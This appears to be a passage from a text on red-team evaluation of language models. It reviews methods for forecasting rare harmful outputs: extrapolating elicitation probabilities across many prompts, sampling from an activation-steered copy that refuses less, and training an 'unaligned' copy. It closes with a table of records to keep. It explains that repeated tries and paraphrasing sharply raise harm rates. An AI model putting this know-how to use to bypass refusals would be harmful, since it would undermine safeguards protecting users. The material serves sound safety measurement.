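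A prompt that failed once in testing may still work if someone sends it often enough. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a prompt's chance of success on each try its elicitation probability. They measure this probability for a sample of prompts and extrapolate to the highest probability in a much larger set.

The method assumes that, for large *n*, −log *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold, where *p* is the elicitation probability that one prompt in *n* exceeds. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a success chance of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then −log *p* has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3 in base 10. Continuing the pattern gives about 0.6% for one prompt in 10,000 and 2% for one in 100,000. In practice, the researchers fit a line to the ten highest values in the sample.

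In tests with requests about dangerous substances, forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes tested. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of that answer. The fitted line depends heavily on which ten prompts happen to be in the sample.

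An evaluator could apply this method to an archive by sending each recorded message to the target many times, then forecasting the results for a larger set of similar messages. Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and they note that real adversaries may adapt to the model. The method can therefore forecast what happens when attackers send more messages like the recorded ones, but not when they find a new approach.

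### Sampling from an unsafe copy of the model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and looks for rare harmful replies. Its method shifts the target model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, samples replies from this unsafe version, and uses importance weights to estimate how often the original model would give harmful replies.

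To keep the weights from growing too large on long replies, the researchers can mix the two models' token probabilities, or use the unsafe version for only the first few tokens and the original model for the rest. Every token after the switch then has a ratio of 1.

They tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models. Its estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of requests over the 10,000 ordinary samples. Judge errors also add up over many samples and could account for some of that rise.

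When another model paraphrased the requests without optimizing them to be more effective, the chance of harm also often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%. An evaluator whose archive holds only one wording of each attack can therefore badly misjudge the risk from an attacker's goal, even after thousands of replays.

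The method requires access to the model's parameters, and the researchers tested it only on single messages and on models that don't reason before answering. To extend it to conversations with several turns, they propose adding a simulated user and multiplying together the weights for each reply. This would bring back the problem of weights that grow with every turn, and it would add any error in the simulated user.

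Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probability of rarer events by training a modified copy of the model to produce them, without needing examples of the event. On a test that checks whether certain tokens appear, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. Its errors were still large. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That may be accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-billion one, but not to detect a modest improvement between two models.

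### What to record with each transcript

Many of these methods need information that nobody can recover after the red team has gone home and the developer has retired the source model. The most useful records are:

| Record | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| Every attempt, including failures, restarts and abandoned branches | Estimating success over all attempts, not just the ones that worked |
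| Exact model version, system instructions, tools and sampling settings | Rerunning the source model under the original conditions |
| Full replies and, where available, their token probabilities | Importance weighting, or weighting by class of reply |
| The attacker's goal, time limit, number of tries and access to earlier results | Giving live or simulated attackers the same task and budget |
| Repeated runs on the source model | Separating a real change in the target from luck in the original result |
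| The judge's version, instructions and individual scores | Relabelling old and new replies in the same way |
| How the team chose each scenario, with the probability of selection | Weighting the results back to the full set of scenarios |

Owiredu-Ashley's logs are a useful example of how to record automated attacks. They store each round's attack message and reply, every judge's score and reasoning, and a marker for rounds in which the attacker refused. Without that marker, a later reader could mistake the attacker's refusal for the target's resistance.
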